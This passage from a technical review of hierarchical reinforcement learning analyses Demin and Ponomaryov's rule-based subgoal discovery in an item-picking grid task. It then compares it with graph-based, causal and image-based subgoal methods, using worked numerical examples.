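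Ties are another gap, and they should be common in this task because so many rules have a probability of 1. Suppose the agent is ready for a type 3 item and has one in front of it and another on its right. Picking up the item in front takes one action and picking up the other takes two, but both chains have a fitness of 1. The rule against longer chains does not help, since the two chains start from different situations. The agent may therefore turn right, which puts one item in front of it and the other on its left, so it faces a similar choice again. If it chooses between the chains with equal probability each time, it will make one unnecessary turn on average.

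Nilsson considered the objection that his robots might hop erratically between paths. He answered that every successful action would still bring them closer to the goal, provided they had a reasonable measure of the remaining effort. He also used a fixed rule to break ties. Fitness ignores the number of steps when every step is certain, so it is not a reasonable measure of remaining effort. Demin and Ponomaryov read the chains from each experiment and judged them optimal after the first round of learning. But a chain can be the quickest way to one item while a different item is closer.

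### A goal in place of a reward

Demin and Ponomaryov present their method as different from most reinforcement learning because it has no reward function. The designer instead tells the agent what counts as success, using the description Center(type3), PickedUp. It would be easy to turn this into a reward function that gives 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

Researchers who train agents to reach specified goals routinely make this conversion. In *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025) define a goal as a set of facts that must be true of a state. They describe two common ways to turn it into a reward: rewarding the agent only when it reaches the goal, or penalising it at every step until it does. *Safety Guaranteed Manipulation Based on Reinforcement Learning Planner and Model Predictive Control Actor* (2023) similarly treats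 each goal as a true-or-false test of the state, and the agent receives −1 until the state passes. The rule search in Demin and Ponomaryov's agent uses the goal description directly, counting how often an action led to a state that matches it.

The claim is therefore correct in a narrow sense. The designer does not have to decide how many points a type 2 item is worth, and anyone can read the agent's goal. But the designer still needs to provide sensors that can indicate success. Without PickedUp, the agent could not distinguish taking an item from standing on it.

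A description of the goal also leaves out information that a reward can include. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1, the item in front would be worth 1 and the item at the side 0.9, which would break the tie. In a sales funnel, a firm may care about the size of a purchase and the cost of winning it, but every purchase meets a goal such as "the customer buys" equally well. In their introduction to Probabilistic Law Discovery, Demin and Ponomaryov describe another agent that uses rewards. It learns rules that predict the reward from its situation and actions, then follows the applicable rule with the highest predicted reward. They say it needs more experience than the agent with rule chains but has fewer components, which generally require less computation.

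In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a learner that receives only a single goal state, with no explicit reward. They proved, under an assumption about how training shapes its internal representations, that the learner maximises an implicit reward, the similarity between its representations of the states it visits and of the goal. This similarity falls in places the learner has searched without success, which drives it to search elsewhere. Fitness plays a comparable role in Demin and Ponomaryov's agent and is much easier to interpret, but it doesn't guide the agent when no chain applies.

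## Discovering subgoals by their effect on the success of plans

The best plan for picking up a type 3 item depends on the invented predicate HasType2, so the agent first has to work out that picking up a type 2 item is an event worth remembering. Demin and Ponomaryov use a statistical test to find such events. A description of a situation becomes a subgoal if the agent's plans for a goal succeed more often after the agent has reached that situation.

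Many other methods look for bottleneck states, such as doorways, that lie on many routes through the environment. These methods would be little help here. A new type 2 item appears at a random position whenever the agent takes one, so no particular cell is important, and the agent instead needs to know what it has done.

### Counting complete attempts

The test needs a measure of how often a rule chain succeeds. Fitness is unsuitable because it can be high for a sequence of moves that the agent has never made. The record then contains no evidence about whether some earlier event would have made the sequence more successful. Demin and Ponomaryov therefore use a second measure, frequency fitness:

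frequency fitness = E / S

S is the number of times in the record that the agent passed through all the chain's situations in order and took the action given for each. E is the number of those attempts that ended in the goal. If the agent has never followed the chain, the chain's frequency fitness is undefined.

The two measures can differ sharply. In the earlier example, where a description merged states 2a and 2b, two chains both had a fitness of 0.5, although one always worked and the other never did. Their frequency fitness would be 1 and 0. The search for subgoals needs this sensitivity to what happened earlier.

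Frequency fitness also ignores slips before a chain's last action, because it counts only attempts in which the agent reaches that action. If the first step of a two-step chain on slippery ice works 60% of the time and the second 90%, the chain's fitness is 0.54 but its frequency fitness is 0.9. This makes no difference in the item-picking task, where turning never fails.

Long chains are a bigger problem because the agent rarely completes them by accident. An agent that chooses at random among three actions will take a particular four-action sequence on average once in 81 tries, even when it starts in the right place. Most of the early evidence therefore comes from short chains.

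### Algorithm 3 step by step

Algorithm 3 takes the record and one goal, and works as follows:

1. It builds chains for the goal with Algorithm 2, using frequency fitness in place of fitness.
2. For every recorded success, it finds the chains that ended there and keeps the one with the highest frequency fitness, or several if they tie. If the record contains no successes, it stops.
3. It picks a candidate, which can be any combination of sensor readings that occurred together at some point in the record. It creates a new predicate that is true once the agent has been in that situation.
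4. It adds the new predicate to every step of the chains it kept.
5. It compares the success rate of these chains with and without the predicate. If the rate rises by at least β, the candidate becomes a subgoal of the goal. Otherwise, the algorithm deletes the predicate.
6. It tests the remaining candidates in the same way.

Demin and Ponomaryov set β to 0.2 in their experiments, so a candidate had to raise the success rate by at least 20 percentage points.

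The following counts are invented. An agent in the task with three item types has taken 2,000 random actions. It moved onto a type 3 item 60 times and picked it up 12 of those times, so the chain "Front(type3) {move}" has a frequency fitness of 0.20. The table shows three candidate subgoals. The second column counts only the attempts the agent made after reaching the candidate situation in the current round.

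| Candidate situation | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center(type2), PickedUp | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.80 | Kept |
| Center(type1), PickedUp | 34 | 12 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Rejected |
| Left(wall) | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Rejected |

Picking up a type 2 item accounts for all the difference between success and failure, so the first candidate easily passes. Having stood beside a wall doesn't affect whether the agent can take an item, but it still shows a small gain, because the longer a round has lasted, the more likely the agent is both to have met a wall and to have collected the earlier items. The threshold β is meant to exclude such coincidences.

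Picking up a type 1 item is a less clear case. The agent needs a type 1 item before it can take a type 3, but only because it needs a type 1 to get a type 2. The gain falls just short of the threshold. If five of the failures had come before the type 1 pick-up instead of after it, the success rate would have been 12 out of 29, or 0.41, and the agent would have made the pick-up a direct subgoal of taking a type 3 item. The hierarchy can therefore depend on chance during exploration as well as on the task.

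With several chains, the algorithm divides the number of different transitions that ended a chain successfully by the number that started one. Its designers call the result an average, but it is not the average of the chains' success rates. Suppose the agent turned left to face the item in 10 of the 60 attempts, and 3 of these succeeded. The chain that begins with the turn has a frequency fitness of 0.30, so it is the best chain for those three successes. The 60 moves and 10 turns give 70 starts, but there are still 12 successful endings, so the combined rate is 0.17. With HasType2 added, there are 15 starts and 12 successful endings, a rate of 0.80, even though both chains now succeed every time. The candidate still passes, but its measured gain is smaller than its real effect.

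(Under the published settings, the agent would not have built the longer chain at this stage, because the fitness of the shorter one is below 0.5.)

The second step makes the method depend on early luck. In the task with three item types, the agent must collect all three in the right order by chance during its first 2,000 actions. If it doesn't, it has no successful chains to improve and finds no subgoals in that round of learning. Each additional item type would make success by chance less likely.

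### Building the hierarchy

A new subgoal is itself a goal, so the agent can run Algorithm 3 on it. With Center(type2), PickedUp as the goal, the algorithm looks for earlier events that make taking a type 2 item more likely, and finds Center(type1), PickedUp. It can then search for a subgoal that leads to taking a type 1 item, but nothing needs to come before that, so the hierarchy ends there. The designers do not set the number of levels in advance.

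The agent also needs a rule for when an achieved subgoal no longer counts. In Demin and Ponomaryov's method, reaching a goal resets all the subgoals below it. When the agent takes a type 2 item, HasType1 becomes false. When it takes a type 3 item, HasType1 and HasType2 are both false and a new round begins.

Without this reset, HasType1 would be a poor predictor of whether the agent can pick up a type 2 item. The agent can take only one type 2 item per round, so once it has one, further attempts fail. Suppose it moved onto a type 2 item 50 times after collecting a type 1, and in 20 of these cases it already had a type 2. The rule "Front(type2), HasType1, move → Center(type2), PickedUp" would have a probability of 0.6. If taking a type 2 item resets HasType1, those 20 failures no longer match the rule and its probability is 1.

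The same problem arises at the bottom of the hierarchy, where a reset cannot solve it. The agent can take a type 1 item only if it has not already taken one in that round. The rules cannot express "not", so the agent can't add this condition. Any failed attempts to take a second type 1 item therefore lower the rule's probability.

The name HasType2 is for human readers. The agent takes an unused name from an unlimited supply and stores it with the description Center(type2), PickedUp. It would behave the same if the name were G17. *Don't Forget Imagination!* (Vityaev and Mantsivoda, 2025) retells the task as a four-course lunch in which the agent must eat an appetizer, a soup and a main course before the dessert. The invented predicate becomes Eaten(mainCourse), and it raises the probability of the dessert rule to 1. The paper reports no new experiments, but its version shows that the learning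 method does not depend on what the items are called.

A label can also mislead, because "has" suggests that the agent is carrying the item now. The predicate actually means that the agent once reached the situation and has not reached a higher goal since, so HasType2 would stay true even if a thief took the type 2 item. To know exactly what an invented predicate means, a person must look up both its stored description and the goals above it in the hierarchy. This is easy with two sensor readings and two subgoals, but it would take longer with dozens of invented predicates that had seven or eight readings each.

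### Demin's foraging agent

Demin, one of the method's two designers, presented an earlier version in *Deep Learning of Adaptive Control Systems Based on a Logical-probabilistic Approach* (2021). The agent in that paper solved a three-stage foraging problem with two nested subgoals. The "deep" in the title refers to the hierarchy of goals, and the agent contains no neural network. The agent's task is almost identical to item-picking with three types. It has the same grid size and number of sensors, but food replaces the items.

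Demin based the design on a theory by the neurophysiologist Pyotr Anokhin, in which an organism's activity consists of "functional systems", each of which produces one useful result. In the program, each goal has its own functional system, with a list of subgoals and a set of rules. To plan, the system for the main goal gets estimates from the systems below it of how likely they are to succeed from the current situation. It then chooses a plan and passes control down until it reaches a system that can act.

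Earlier agents of this type could use only subgoals that they could sense directly. On a two-stage version of the task, for example, they needed an extra sensor that showed whether they had eaten food of the first type. Demin removed this need by separating the goal, which is a situation to reach, from the "result", which is the fact that the agent has reached it. Earlier designs had combined the two. The result stays available after the situation has passed, and it became the invented predicate of the 2022 agent.

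Demin gives an example from the subgoal search. After 2,000 random steps, one of the chains leading to type 3 food was to turn left when the food was on the left, then step forward. It had succeeded about 20% of the time. With the result of eating type 2 food added to each step, the rate rose to 100%. The threshold for a subgoal was a gain of 0.5, so the agent kept it. It found the first stage in the same way. (The paper prints the description of that subgoal with food of type 3, apparently a misprint for type 1.)

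In a series of test runs, the agent consistently found both subgoals and behaved optimally after 2,000 steps. Demin does not give the number of runs or any scores, so the results are evidence that the method can work but don't show how well.

Demin's agent kept a candidate if it raised any single chain's success rate by more than the threshold, whereas Algorithm 3 uses the combined success rate of all the best chains. A single chain's success rate can easily be misleading when it is based on few attempts. If the agent has followed a chain five times and succeeded once, any event that happened before the success but not before the failures raises the chain's success rate from 20% to 100%. The combined rate is based on more attempts, which should make such coincidences less common.

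### False subgoals and the number of candidates

Demin acknowledges that the search can return false subgoals, which he calls "noise". These are situations that happened to occur in the agent's history together with the real ones. He suggests filtering them out by counting how many of the agent's successes came after each candidate. A real subgoal should precede the most successes.

The invented record above shows why a filter is useful. Suppose that in 9 of the 12 successes, the cell to the agent's left was empty when the agent picked up the type 2 item. The candidate Center(type2), PickedUp, Left(empty) would have a success rate of 9 out of 9. Its gain would be 0.80, the same as for the correct description, although the empty cell is irrelevant. Demin's filter would select the correct description over this one because it covers all 12 successes.

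Algorithm 3, as published, has no such filter. It checks only that the agent does not already have a subgoal with exactly the same description, so it would keep both versions. It also has no minimum number of attempts, so a view of the grid that the agent saw once, shortly before its only successful attempt in that round, would have a success rate of 1 out of 1. The statistical test from the rule search would later remove rules with too little evidence, but the false subgoal would stay in the hierarchy. Demin and Ponomaryov do not report how many predicates their agent invented with two or three item types, so it is hard to tell whether this happened in practice.

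The search also requires a lot of computation because there are so many candidates. Each situation includes nine cell readings, which can be combined in 511 ways, so a record of 2,000 situations could contain up to about a million candidates. For each one, the algorithm must go through the best chains again and recount their attempts and successes. Every additional sensor doubles the number of combinations per situation. The earlier limit of one sensor reading per premise does not help, because it applies to rules rather than subgoals, and the correct subgoals here need two readings.

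Demin's version has a setting for the maximum number of readings in a candidate. With a maximum of two, the ten sensors in the item-picking task allow only about a thousand candidates, but the agent would miss a subgoal that takes three readings to describe. Demin and Ponomaryov do not mention such a limit for Algorithm 3 or report running times.

The agent discovers which events matter, but it can describe these subgoals only with the sensors that people chose for it. Without PickedUp, it would have no accurate description of taking a type 2 item. Demin and Ponomaryov note more generally, in their introduction to Probabilistic Law Discovery, that a person must define the basic predicates and that this takes skilled work.

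### The item-picking experiments

Demin and Ponomaryov tested the complete agent on the 25 by 25 grid with one, two and three item types. They measured goals reached per 1,000 actions and averaged the scores over ten runs to reduce the effect of where the items happened to appear. Each run lasted at most 10,000 actions. The agent reran its learning modules every 100 actions in the task with one item type and every 2,000 in the two harder tasks, where it could therefore learn at most five times per run.

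| Item types (k) | Random actions at the start | Subgoals needed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | Relatively high performance after the first 100 actions, and no subgoals found |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1 | Larger swings in performance than with one type |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2 | High performance after the first round of learning, but only if the agent could find more than one subgoal |

In the task with one item type, every attempt to take an item succeeds, so the agent gains nothing from remembering the past. It correctly invented no predicates, and its performance came entirely from the rules and chains.

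The most informative experiment used the task with three item types, which was designed to require two subgoals. It compared an agent that could discover any number of subgoals with one that could discover only one. The first agent did well as soon as it had learned from its 2,000 random actions, so it must have found both levels of the hierarchy in a single round of learning. The second struggled throughout. An agent with one subgoal can learn to get a type 2 item before a type 3, but then it has no way of recording whether it is ready to take a type 2.

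Demin and Ponomaryov did not run any other learning method for comparison, including the two earlier systems they name as closest to theirs in supporting deep hierarchies. These are skill chaining, which builds skills backwards from the goal, and FeUdal Networks, in which one neural network sets subgoals for another. A simple Q-table would not have been a fair comparison because it has no memory, but a neural network with memory could have been.

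The scores would also be hard to compare with later work, because they depend heavily on how close together the items are, and the paper does not give the number of items on the grid. Demin and Ponomaryov did not calculate how many goals a perfect agent could have reached with the same sensors, so it is unclear how much their agent lost by wandering at random when no suitable item was nearby.

They judged the chains to be optimal by reading them, without a proof, and say that optimality still needs a theoretical investigation. Their judgement also does not cover how the agent behaves when no chain applies, which is when it performed worst.

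### Tasks the method does not handle

Demin and Ponomaryov describe several limits of their method. Once the agent achieves a subgoal, it can't lose it except by reaching a higher goal, and achieving one subgoal can't make another impossible. Outside the test grid, subgoals are often lost or blocked by other subgoals. In a sales funnel, which they suggest as a possible application, an interested customer may lose interest, and one who accepts a free basic version may never buy the full one. An agent with a predicate for "interested" would treat it as true until the sale and might keep following a plan that no longer works.

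A second limit is that the agent can miss subgoals that are hard to reach but make the rest of the task much faster. Demin and Ponomaryov say that their agent tends to prefer a more accessible subgoal because most of the successful attempts in its record pass through it. Algorithm 3 adds to the problem because it measures improvement by counting successes and ignores how long they take. For example, if a traveller can always reach a town on foot in 40 moves, or in 10 moves with a ferry ticket that is difficult to find, the agent would not make the ticket a subgoal because the success rate is already 100% without it.

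Another limitation is that the agent explores randomly. Subgoals do not direct it to unfamiliar parts of the grid, and they are hardest to discover in long tasks with rare successes, where they should help most.

Unusual early experience can leave the agent with faulty rules for a long time, as in the example of an area where items lie close together. Subgoals may be even harder to correct. The probability of a rule changes as new transitions arrive, but the published version of Algorithm 3 skips any candidate that is already a subgoal of the same goal. It therefore never retests a subgoal, so one that passed because of an early coincidence remains.

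Testing candidates one at a time can also make the agent reject subgoals it needs. Suppose a door opens only if the agent has three keys, which it can collect in any order, and that during random exploration it holds each key half the time, independently of the others. Its attempts to open the door succeed 12.5% of the time overall, and 25% of the time when it has a particular key. The gain of 12.5 percentage points is below the 20-point threshold, so the agent rejects all three keys. If the door needed only two keys, having either one would raise the success rate from 25% to 50%, and the agent would keep both.

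A lower threshold would solve the problem with three keys but let in more false subgoals. The item-picking task doesn't require this trade-off because the agent must collect items in a fixed order. An agent that has a type 2 item must already have collected a type 1, so a single predicate is enough to make the last step certain, however many steps came before it. Demin and Ponomaryov consider the task general enough to test the discovery of subgoals at various depths. It tests subgoals up to two levels below the main goal, but not goals that depend on several separate achievements at once.

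## Discovering subgoals from the map of states

Demin and Ponomaryov's agent looks for past events that make its plans work. Most other methods for discrete environments start from a transition graph, which has a dot for every state and an arrow wherever an action can lead from one state to another. In a grid world, the graph looks like the floor plan, and a doorway is a dot that joins two densely connected groups of dots. Researchers have proposed several definitions of a "doorway" that also apply to puzzles, board games and taxi tasks.

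### States that successful attempts have in common

*Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density* (McGovern and Barto, 2001) identifies subgoals as states that the agent visits on successful attempts but not on failed ones. *Faster MIL-based Subgoal Identification for Reinforcement Learning by Tuning Fewer Hyperparameters* (Sunel, Çilden and Polat, 2024) illustrates the idea with a grid of two rooms joined by a gateway. The agent starts in the left room and the goal is in the right one, so every successful attempt passes through the gateway.

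Diverse density comes from multi-instance learning, in which a learner receives labels for groups of items, called bags, but not for individual items. Here, each attempt is a bag of visited states with the label "success" or "failure". A state's diverse density is a product with one factor per attempt. The factor is high if a successful attempt passed through or near the state, or if a failed attempt stayed away from it.

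Suppose each attempt contributes a factor of 0.9 if it fits this pattern and 0.1 if it doesn't. After three successes and two failures, a gateway that appears in all the successes and neither failure scores 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A cell in the left room that appears in two successes and both failures scores 0.9² × 0.1³, or about 0.0008. If the agent reached the gateway on one failed attempt and then ran out of time, the gateway's score would fall to about 0.07.

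The result is easy to read when the states are places, since a person can mark the cell on a floor plan. However, *Skill characterization based on betweenness* (Şimşek and Barto, 2008) points out that the agent must solve the task at least once, and usually many times, before it has enough successes to compare. The method also misses doorways that are not on the way to the current goal, even though they would help if the goal moved.

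### Cuts and betweenness

Graph methods can find doorways before the agent has reached its goal. For example, two rooms of three by three cells, joined by a one-cell doorway between the middle cells of their facing sides, form a grid of 19 cells with 26 connections between neighbours. Removing one connection at the doorway separates the rooms, whereas isolating even a corner cell requires removing two.

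Q-Cut, a method from 2002, looks for such weak points by treating the graph as a network of pipes and finding the smallest cut that would stop the flow. *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning* (Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto, 2004) introduced L-Cut, which cuts a small graph built from the agent's most recent experience, so it doesn't need a complete map.

Even an empty room has a best-scoring cut, so L-Cut and Q-Cut need thresholds to reject meaningless cuts. Sunel and colleagues count four settings for L-Cut and two for Q-Cut, and note that neither method came with a procedure for choosing them. They prefer diverse density partly because it has few settings, each with a limited number of possible values.

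Şimşek and Barto instead use betweenness, which measures how often a state lies on the shortest routes between other states:

betweenness(v) = Σ w(s, t) × σ(s, t, v) / σ(s, t)

The sum covers all pairs of states s and t other than v. σ(s, t) is the number of shortest routes from s to t, and σ(s, t, v) is the number of these that pass through v. The weight w(s, t) lets some pairs count more than others. The table gives results for the two small rooms, with every weight set to 1 and each pair of cells counted once.

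| Cell | Betweenness |
|---|---|
| Doorway | 81 |
| Cell beside the doorway | 85 |
| Centre of a room | 44 |
| Corner far from the doorway | 1.3 |

The doorway lies on every route between the 9 cells of one room and the 9 cells of the other, which gives 81. The cell beside it lies on every route between the 8 other cells in its room and the 10 cells beyond it, which gives 80. It gains 5 more from routes within its room. For example, it lies on the only shortest route between the corners on either side of it, and on three of the six shortest routes between one of these corners and the corner diagonally opposite.

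Under this definition, a subgoal is a state whose betweenness is at least as high as that of its immediate neighbours. The subgoals here are therefore the two cells beside the doorway, not the doorway itself. Şimşek and Barto found the same in their own two-room grid.

Betweenness can also find subgoals where cuts fail. In Tic-Tac-Toe, Şimşek and Barto gave a weight of 1 to routes that ended in a win and 0 to all others. Apart from positions with an immediate win, betweenness peaked at ten positions in which the player could set up a fork, a double threat. In another test, on a grid, the penalty for crossing a dark square was 100 times that for a light one. Light squares between dark areas acted as doorways, although no wall separated the regions. Betweenness identified them, while L-Cut found fewer than 0.05 subgoals per trial.

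Şimşek and Barto found that agents with skills for reaching the betweenness peaks learned faster than agents with only single actions in all five environments they tested. In four of these environments, agents with the same number of skills for reaching randomly chosen states improved much less, so the benefit depended on the choice of subgoals. Calculating betweenness requires the whole graph. Şimşek and Barto also sketched a version that takes less computation by searching small parts of the graph for states that are repeatedly peaks.

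The output is harder to read when a state is more than a location. In the Taxi Domain, each state includes the taxi's position, the passenger's location and the destination. Şimşek and Barto summarise many of the peaks as "taxi is at the passenger location", which is close to what a programmer would write. The algorithm itself produces only individual states, and the summary is wrong when the passenger is waiting at the stop labelled Y, because the peak is then at a different cell.

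### HEXQ and exits

*Discovering Hierarchy in Reinforcement Learning with HEXQ* (Hengst, 2002) introduced HEXQ, a method that orders the variables making up a state by how often they change and creates a level of the hierarchy for each. Hengst's *Variable Resolution Hierarchical RL* gives the example of a ten-storey building with 25 rooms on each floor and nine positions in each room. Position changes most often, followed by room and then floor.

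At the lowest level, HEXQ looks for regions that behave the same way regardless of the values of the slower variables. Walking across a room has the same effect on every floor, so the agent needs to learn it only once. An exit is a state and an action that can take the agent out of the region or end the task, such as "at the north door, move north". The agent must be able to reach every exit with certainty from wherever it enters. The agent learns a skill for each exit, and these skills become the actions at the next level.

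In the building, the top level has ten states, one for each floor, and nine actions. Eight of these take one of the four lifts up or down, and the ninth turns on a coffee machine, which is the goal. HEXQ needs 1,306 values for this task, compared with 13,500 in an ordinary Q-table. For the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven disks, the formulas in Hengst's report give 342 values instead of 13,122. In a 10 by 10 maze, HEXQ reduced 40,000 values to 15,844 with no loss of performance. A rougher version needed 5,108, but its routes were 6% longer on average.

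Exits are easy to read because each combines a condition with an action, much like the first half of an environment rule. Each level is also tied to a named variable, but a designer must supply suitable variables. If every room had a different wall layout, few regions would behave alike and HEXQ would save little.

### Clusters at several levels

Evans and Şimşek (2023), in *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, divide the transition graph into clusters and learn skills for moving between neighbouring ones. They choose the clusters by modularity:

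modularity = Σ (eᵢ − ρ aᵢ²)

For each cluster i, eᵢ is the share of the graph's connections that lie entirely inside it, and aᵢ is the share with at least one end in it. Lower values of the resolution parameter ρ favour larger clusters. In the grid with two small rooms, suppose one cluster is the left room plus the doorway and the other is the right room. Of the 26 connections, 25 lie inside a cluster, 14 have at least one end in the left cluster, and 13 have at least one end in the right. With ρ = 1, the modularity is 25/26 − (14/26)² − (13/26)², or about 0.42, compared with 0 for a single cluster covering the whole grid. With ρ = 0.05, which Evans and Şimşek used in most experiments, the single cluster scores higher, at 0.95 compared with 0.93 for the two clusters.

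Finding the best division is NP-complete, so they use an approximate method called the Louvain algorithm:

1. It puts each state in its own cluster.
2. It moves states into neighbouring clusters as long as this raises the modularity.
3. It treats each cluster as a single dot in a smaller graph and repeats the process, until modularity stops rising.

Each round produces one level of the hierarchy. A skill takes the agent from one cluster to the next using skills from the level below, and the lowest-level skills use single actions.

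The algorithm determines the number of levels. It produced four in a grid of rooms, three in the Tower of Hanoi with four disks, and at most eight in a series of office buildings with up to 1,000 floors and about a million states. However, the number of levels depends on ρ. The Tower of Hanoi hierarchy had one level at ρ = 10, and a second appeared at ρ = 3.3. Evans and Şimşek also removed any level whose clusters contained fewer than four states on average.

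In five of six environments, their agent learned faster than the alternatives, including agents with skills based on betweenness. Its advantage was largest in a two-floor office with 2,537 states, where some of the other agents learned nothing. In the Tower of Hanoi, none of the agents with skills did much better than one with only single actions. But the researchers computed all the skills from complete graphs and trained them in advance, so the learning curves don't include the work of discovering them. In a smaller test in the grid of rooms, an agent that built its graph while exploring learned only slightly more slowly than one with a complete graph.

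The highest clusters often have a simple meaning. In the Tower of Hanoi, each one corresponds to a position of the largest disk. In the Taxi Domain with a fixed destination, the passenger is waiting at a different stop in each of three clusters, and is in the taxi or delivered in the fourth. The skills that connect these clusters pick up the passenger.

People recognised these meanings by inspecting coloured drawings of the graphs. The algorithm only lists which states belong together, and a list of a million states is no easier to read than a Q-table. A reader needs a short description that picks out the same states, such as "the largest disk is on the left pole". If no short description fits exactly, the reader must rely on an approximate one, which carries the same risk of error as a surrogate policy.

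*Accelerating Task Generalisation with Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies* (2025) builds a hierarchy from recurring patterns in the agent's behaviour instead of clusters of states. In small environments, its skills transferred to new tasks, and performance improved as the hierarchy deepened. Readers also need a description of a repeated action sequence to tell what it is for.

### Bottlenecks and preconditions

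A bottleneck is a state that many routes through an environment pass through, while a precondition is something that must be true before an action can succeed. They sometimes coincide, as when the only key to a door lies in a fixed place, but either can occur without the other.

A doorway between two rooms is a bottleneck even if the agent and its goal are in the same room and the agent never needs to go through it. In the four-room grid of Sutton and colleagues, the hallways lie on many shortest routes, but the agent can avoid any one of them by going the other way round. Demin and Ponomaryov's test, which checks for a gain in the success of plans, would normally reject such a hallway, because having passed through it doesn't make the agent's next action more likely to succeed.

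In the item-picking task, the agent must have a type 2 item before it can take a type 3 item, but no cell is a bottleneck because the items appear at random. Adding the collected items to the state would only partly solve the problem. The graph would then have one-way connections from "no type 2" to "type 2", but these would be spread across the grid, and each would be on only a few routes. Clustering could group the states on either side of these connections, as it did with the passenger in the taxi, but the designer would already have supplied the important fact by adding the items to the state.

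*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) searches for preconditions by experiment. In its example, a craftsman needs wood and stone to make a pickaxe, and only the pickaxe brings a reward. The designer supplies a list of resources, and obtaining each one is a possible subgoal. The agent first learns to collect the resources available from the start. It then collects one of them, such as stone, acts at random for a while, and records what else it obtains. Later it collects both stone and wood before acting at random, and it sometimes makes a pickaxe.

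These experiments can distinguish direct preconditions from indirect ones. Khorasani and colleagues define a subgoal's causal effect as the difference in the agent's success with and without that subgoal achieved, while specified other subgoals are kept unachieved. In the item-picking task, this measure could show whether a type 1 item directly helps the agent take a type 3 item. If the agent is kept from having a type 2 item, it fails every time, with or without a type 1 item, so the effect is zero. Demin and Ponomaryov's test has no such control and could mistake the type 1 item for a direct subgoal.

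Collecting several things on purpose also helps when a goal has several preconditions. In the earlier example of a door with three keys, each key raised the success rate too little for the agent to notice the effect. An agent that already holds two keys will find that the door always opens with the third and never without it. The method labels such a goal AND because it needs all its preconditions, and labels a goal OR if any one precondition is enough.

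Khorasani and colleagues report that their method needs less training than earlier methods in synthetic tests and in the video game Minecraft. They also prove that, for some types of graph, their way of choosing experiments needs less training than choosing at random. However, they assume that the agent can observe all the relevant variables and never loses a resource it has obtained. The resulting graph is easy to read, with a named resource at each point and an arrow for each dependency. The agent discovers the dependencies, but the designer chooses the named resources.

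### Subgoals for agents that see images

An agent that works from images has no list of cells or resources. *DHP* (2025) describes Discrete Hierarchical Planning, a method for agents that navigate by sight. Many such agents choose subgoals by estimating the distance to them, and errors in these estimates lead to failed plans. Discrete Hierarchical Planning instead makes a yes-or-no check of whether the agent can reach one situation from another.

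The planner splits the journey to a distant goal into two easier journeys, then splits these again until each part is manageable. If every split halves the distance, six rounds of splitting reduce a 64-step journey to single steps. Training favours plans with fewer levels. In a test with 25 rooms, the agent reached its goal every time, compared with 90% for the previous best result, and took fewer steps. The plan is a tree, so a person can easily see which larger goal each subgoal serves. The subgoals themselves are harder to understand because they are unnamed situations in a visual world.

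Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, argue that most methods make subgoals too specific. If a robot's subgoal is to recreate the whole scene in which it first grasped a cup, moving any other object on the table creates a new subgoal. Their agent keeps only the relevant parts of a scene:

1. It estimates how novel each state is and looks for a sudden rise.
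2. It compares the most novel state with duller ones from around the same time.
3. It divides the image into objects and works out which of them caused the rise, for example by replacing each with its earlier appearance.
4. It creates a test that checks only those objects and ignores the rest of the image.

The agent then trains a neural network to make the test true. Bagaria and colleagues evaluated the agent on a grid world with keys and locked doors, a visual version of the Taxi Domain, and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which rewards are rare. In all three, it had better final performance than two agents without skills and a version that compared whole images. In Montezuma's Revenge, a subgoal test was true in a median of about 71 states, so the agent could reuse the skill in different situations.

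Each test is a predicate, like those in Demin and Ponomaryov's agent, but it consists of an image patch rather than a statement. The researchers could draw a box around the patch and describe it in words, such as "the player has the sword near the skulls". Other tests were less sensible. One was true only when the player picked up a key with exactly one life left, and some tracked enemies that the agent couldn't control. The agent chooses subgoals for their novelty without checking whether each detail matters for the task, so a subgoal can be readable but useless.

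### The cost of committing to a skill

All these methods create skills for reaching their subgoals, and an agent usually finishes one skill before choosing another. This can waste time, for example when a gust of wind blows the agent towards a second doorway but it must keep heading for the first. An agent with only single actions can avoid this loss because, as Klissarov and colleagues note, single actions are always enough to express the best policy.

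In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) separate two causes of the loss. The agent sticks with a skill after a better one becomes available, and it learned to choose skills on the assumption that it would have to finish them. In a small grid world with a penalty of 1 per step, the best agent that finished every skill needed 12 steps on average. Letting the same agent reconsider after each step reduced this to 11, and also training it to reconsider reduced it to 8. An agent trained to reconsider but then made to finish its skills needed 14.

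They also tested agents in the four-room grid with two kinds of random disturbance. With slips, a move sometimes took the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and with teleportation it could also land anywhere in the grid. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal when the main disturbance affected one move in three. The agents learned their skills from experience, so hand-written hallway skills don't explain any of the differences.

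| Disturbance and number of skills | Finishes each skill | Same agent, reconsiders at every step | Also trained to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips, 4 skills | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slips, 8 skills | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Teleportation, 4 skills | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Teleportation, 8 skills | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

In all four cases, the training had a larger effect than the change in behaviour alone. Results varied widely between runs with four skills, so the exact size of those gains is uncertain.

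Finishing each skill is still useful while the agent is learning, because it can take the agent to places it would rarely reach otherwise. Agents that reconsidered their choice of skill at every step from the start of training did worse. The agents in the last column of the table finished their skills while collecting experience, but used that experience to learn how to act when free to switch. Liu and Jing prove that, with two levels, an agent with the best policy for finishing its skills never does worse on average if it starts to reconsider at every step. With more levels, the agent can do worse, because a higher level may interrupt a lower one that is pursuing a different reward.

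Demin and Ponomaryov's agent ranks its rule chains again after every action, so it doesn't keep following an outdated plan. But this makes a record of its behaviour harder to read. An entry such as "go to the north door" describes the next several actions if an agent always finishes its skills, but only the next action if the agent can switch at any moment, because it may never reach the door.

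## Learning the order of subgoals as a finite-state machine

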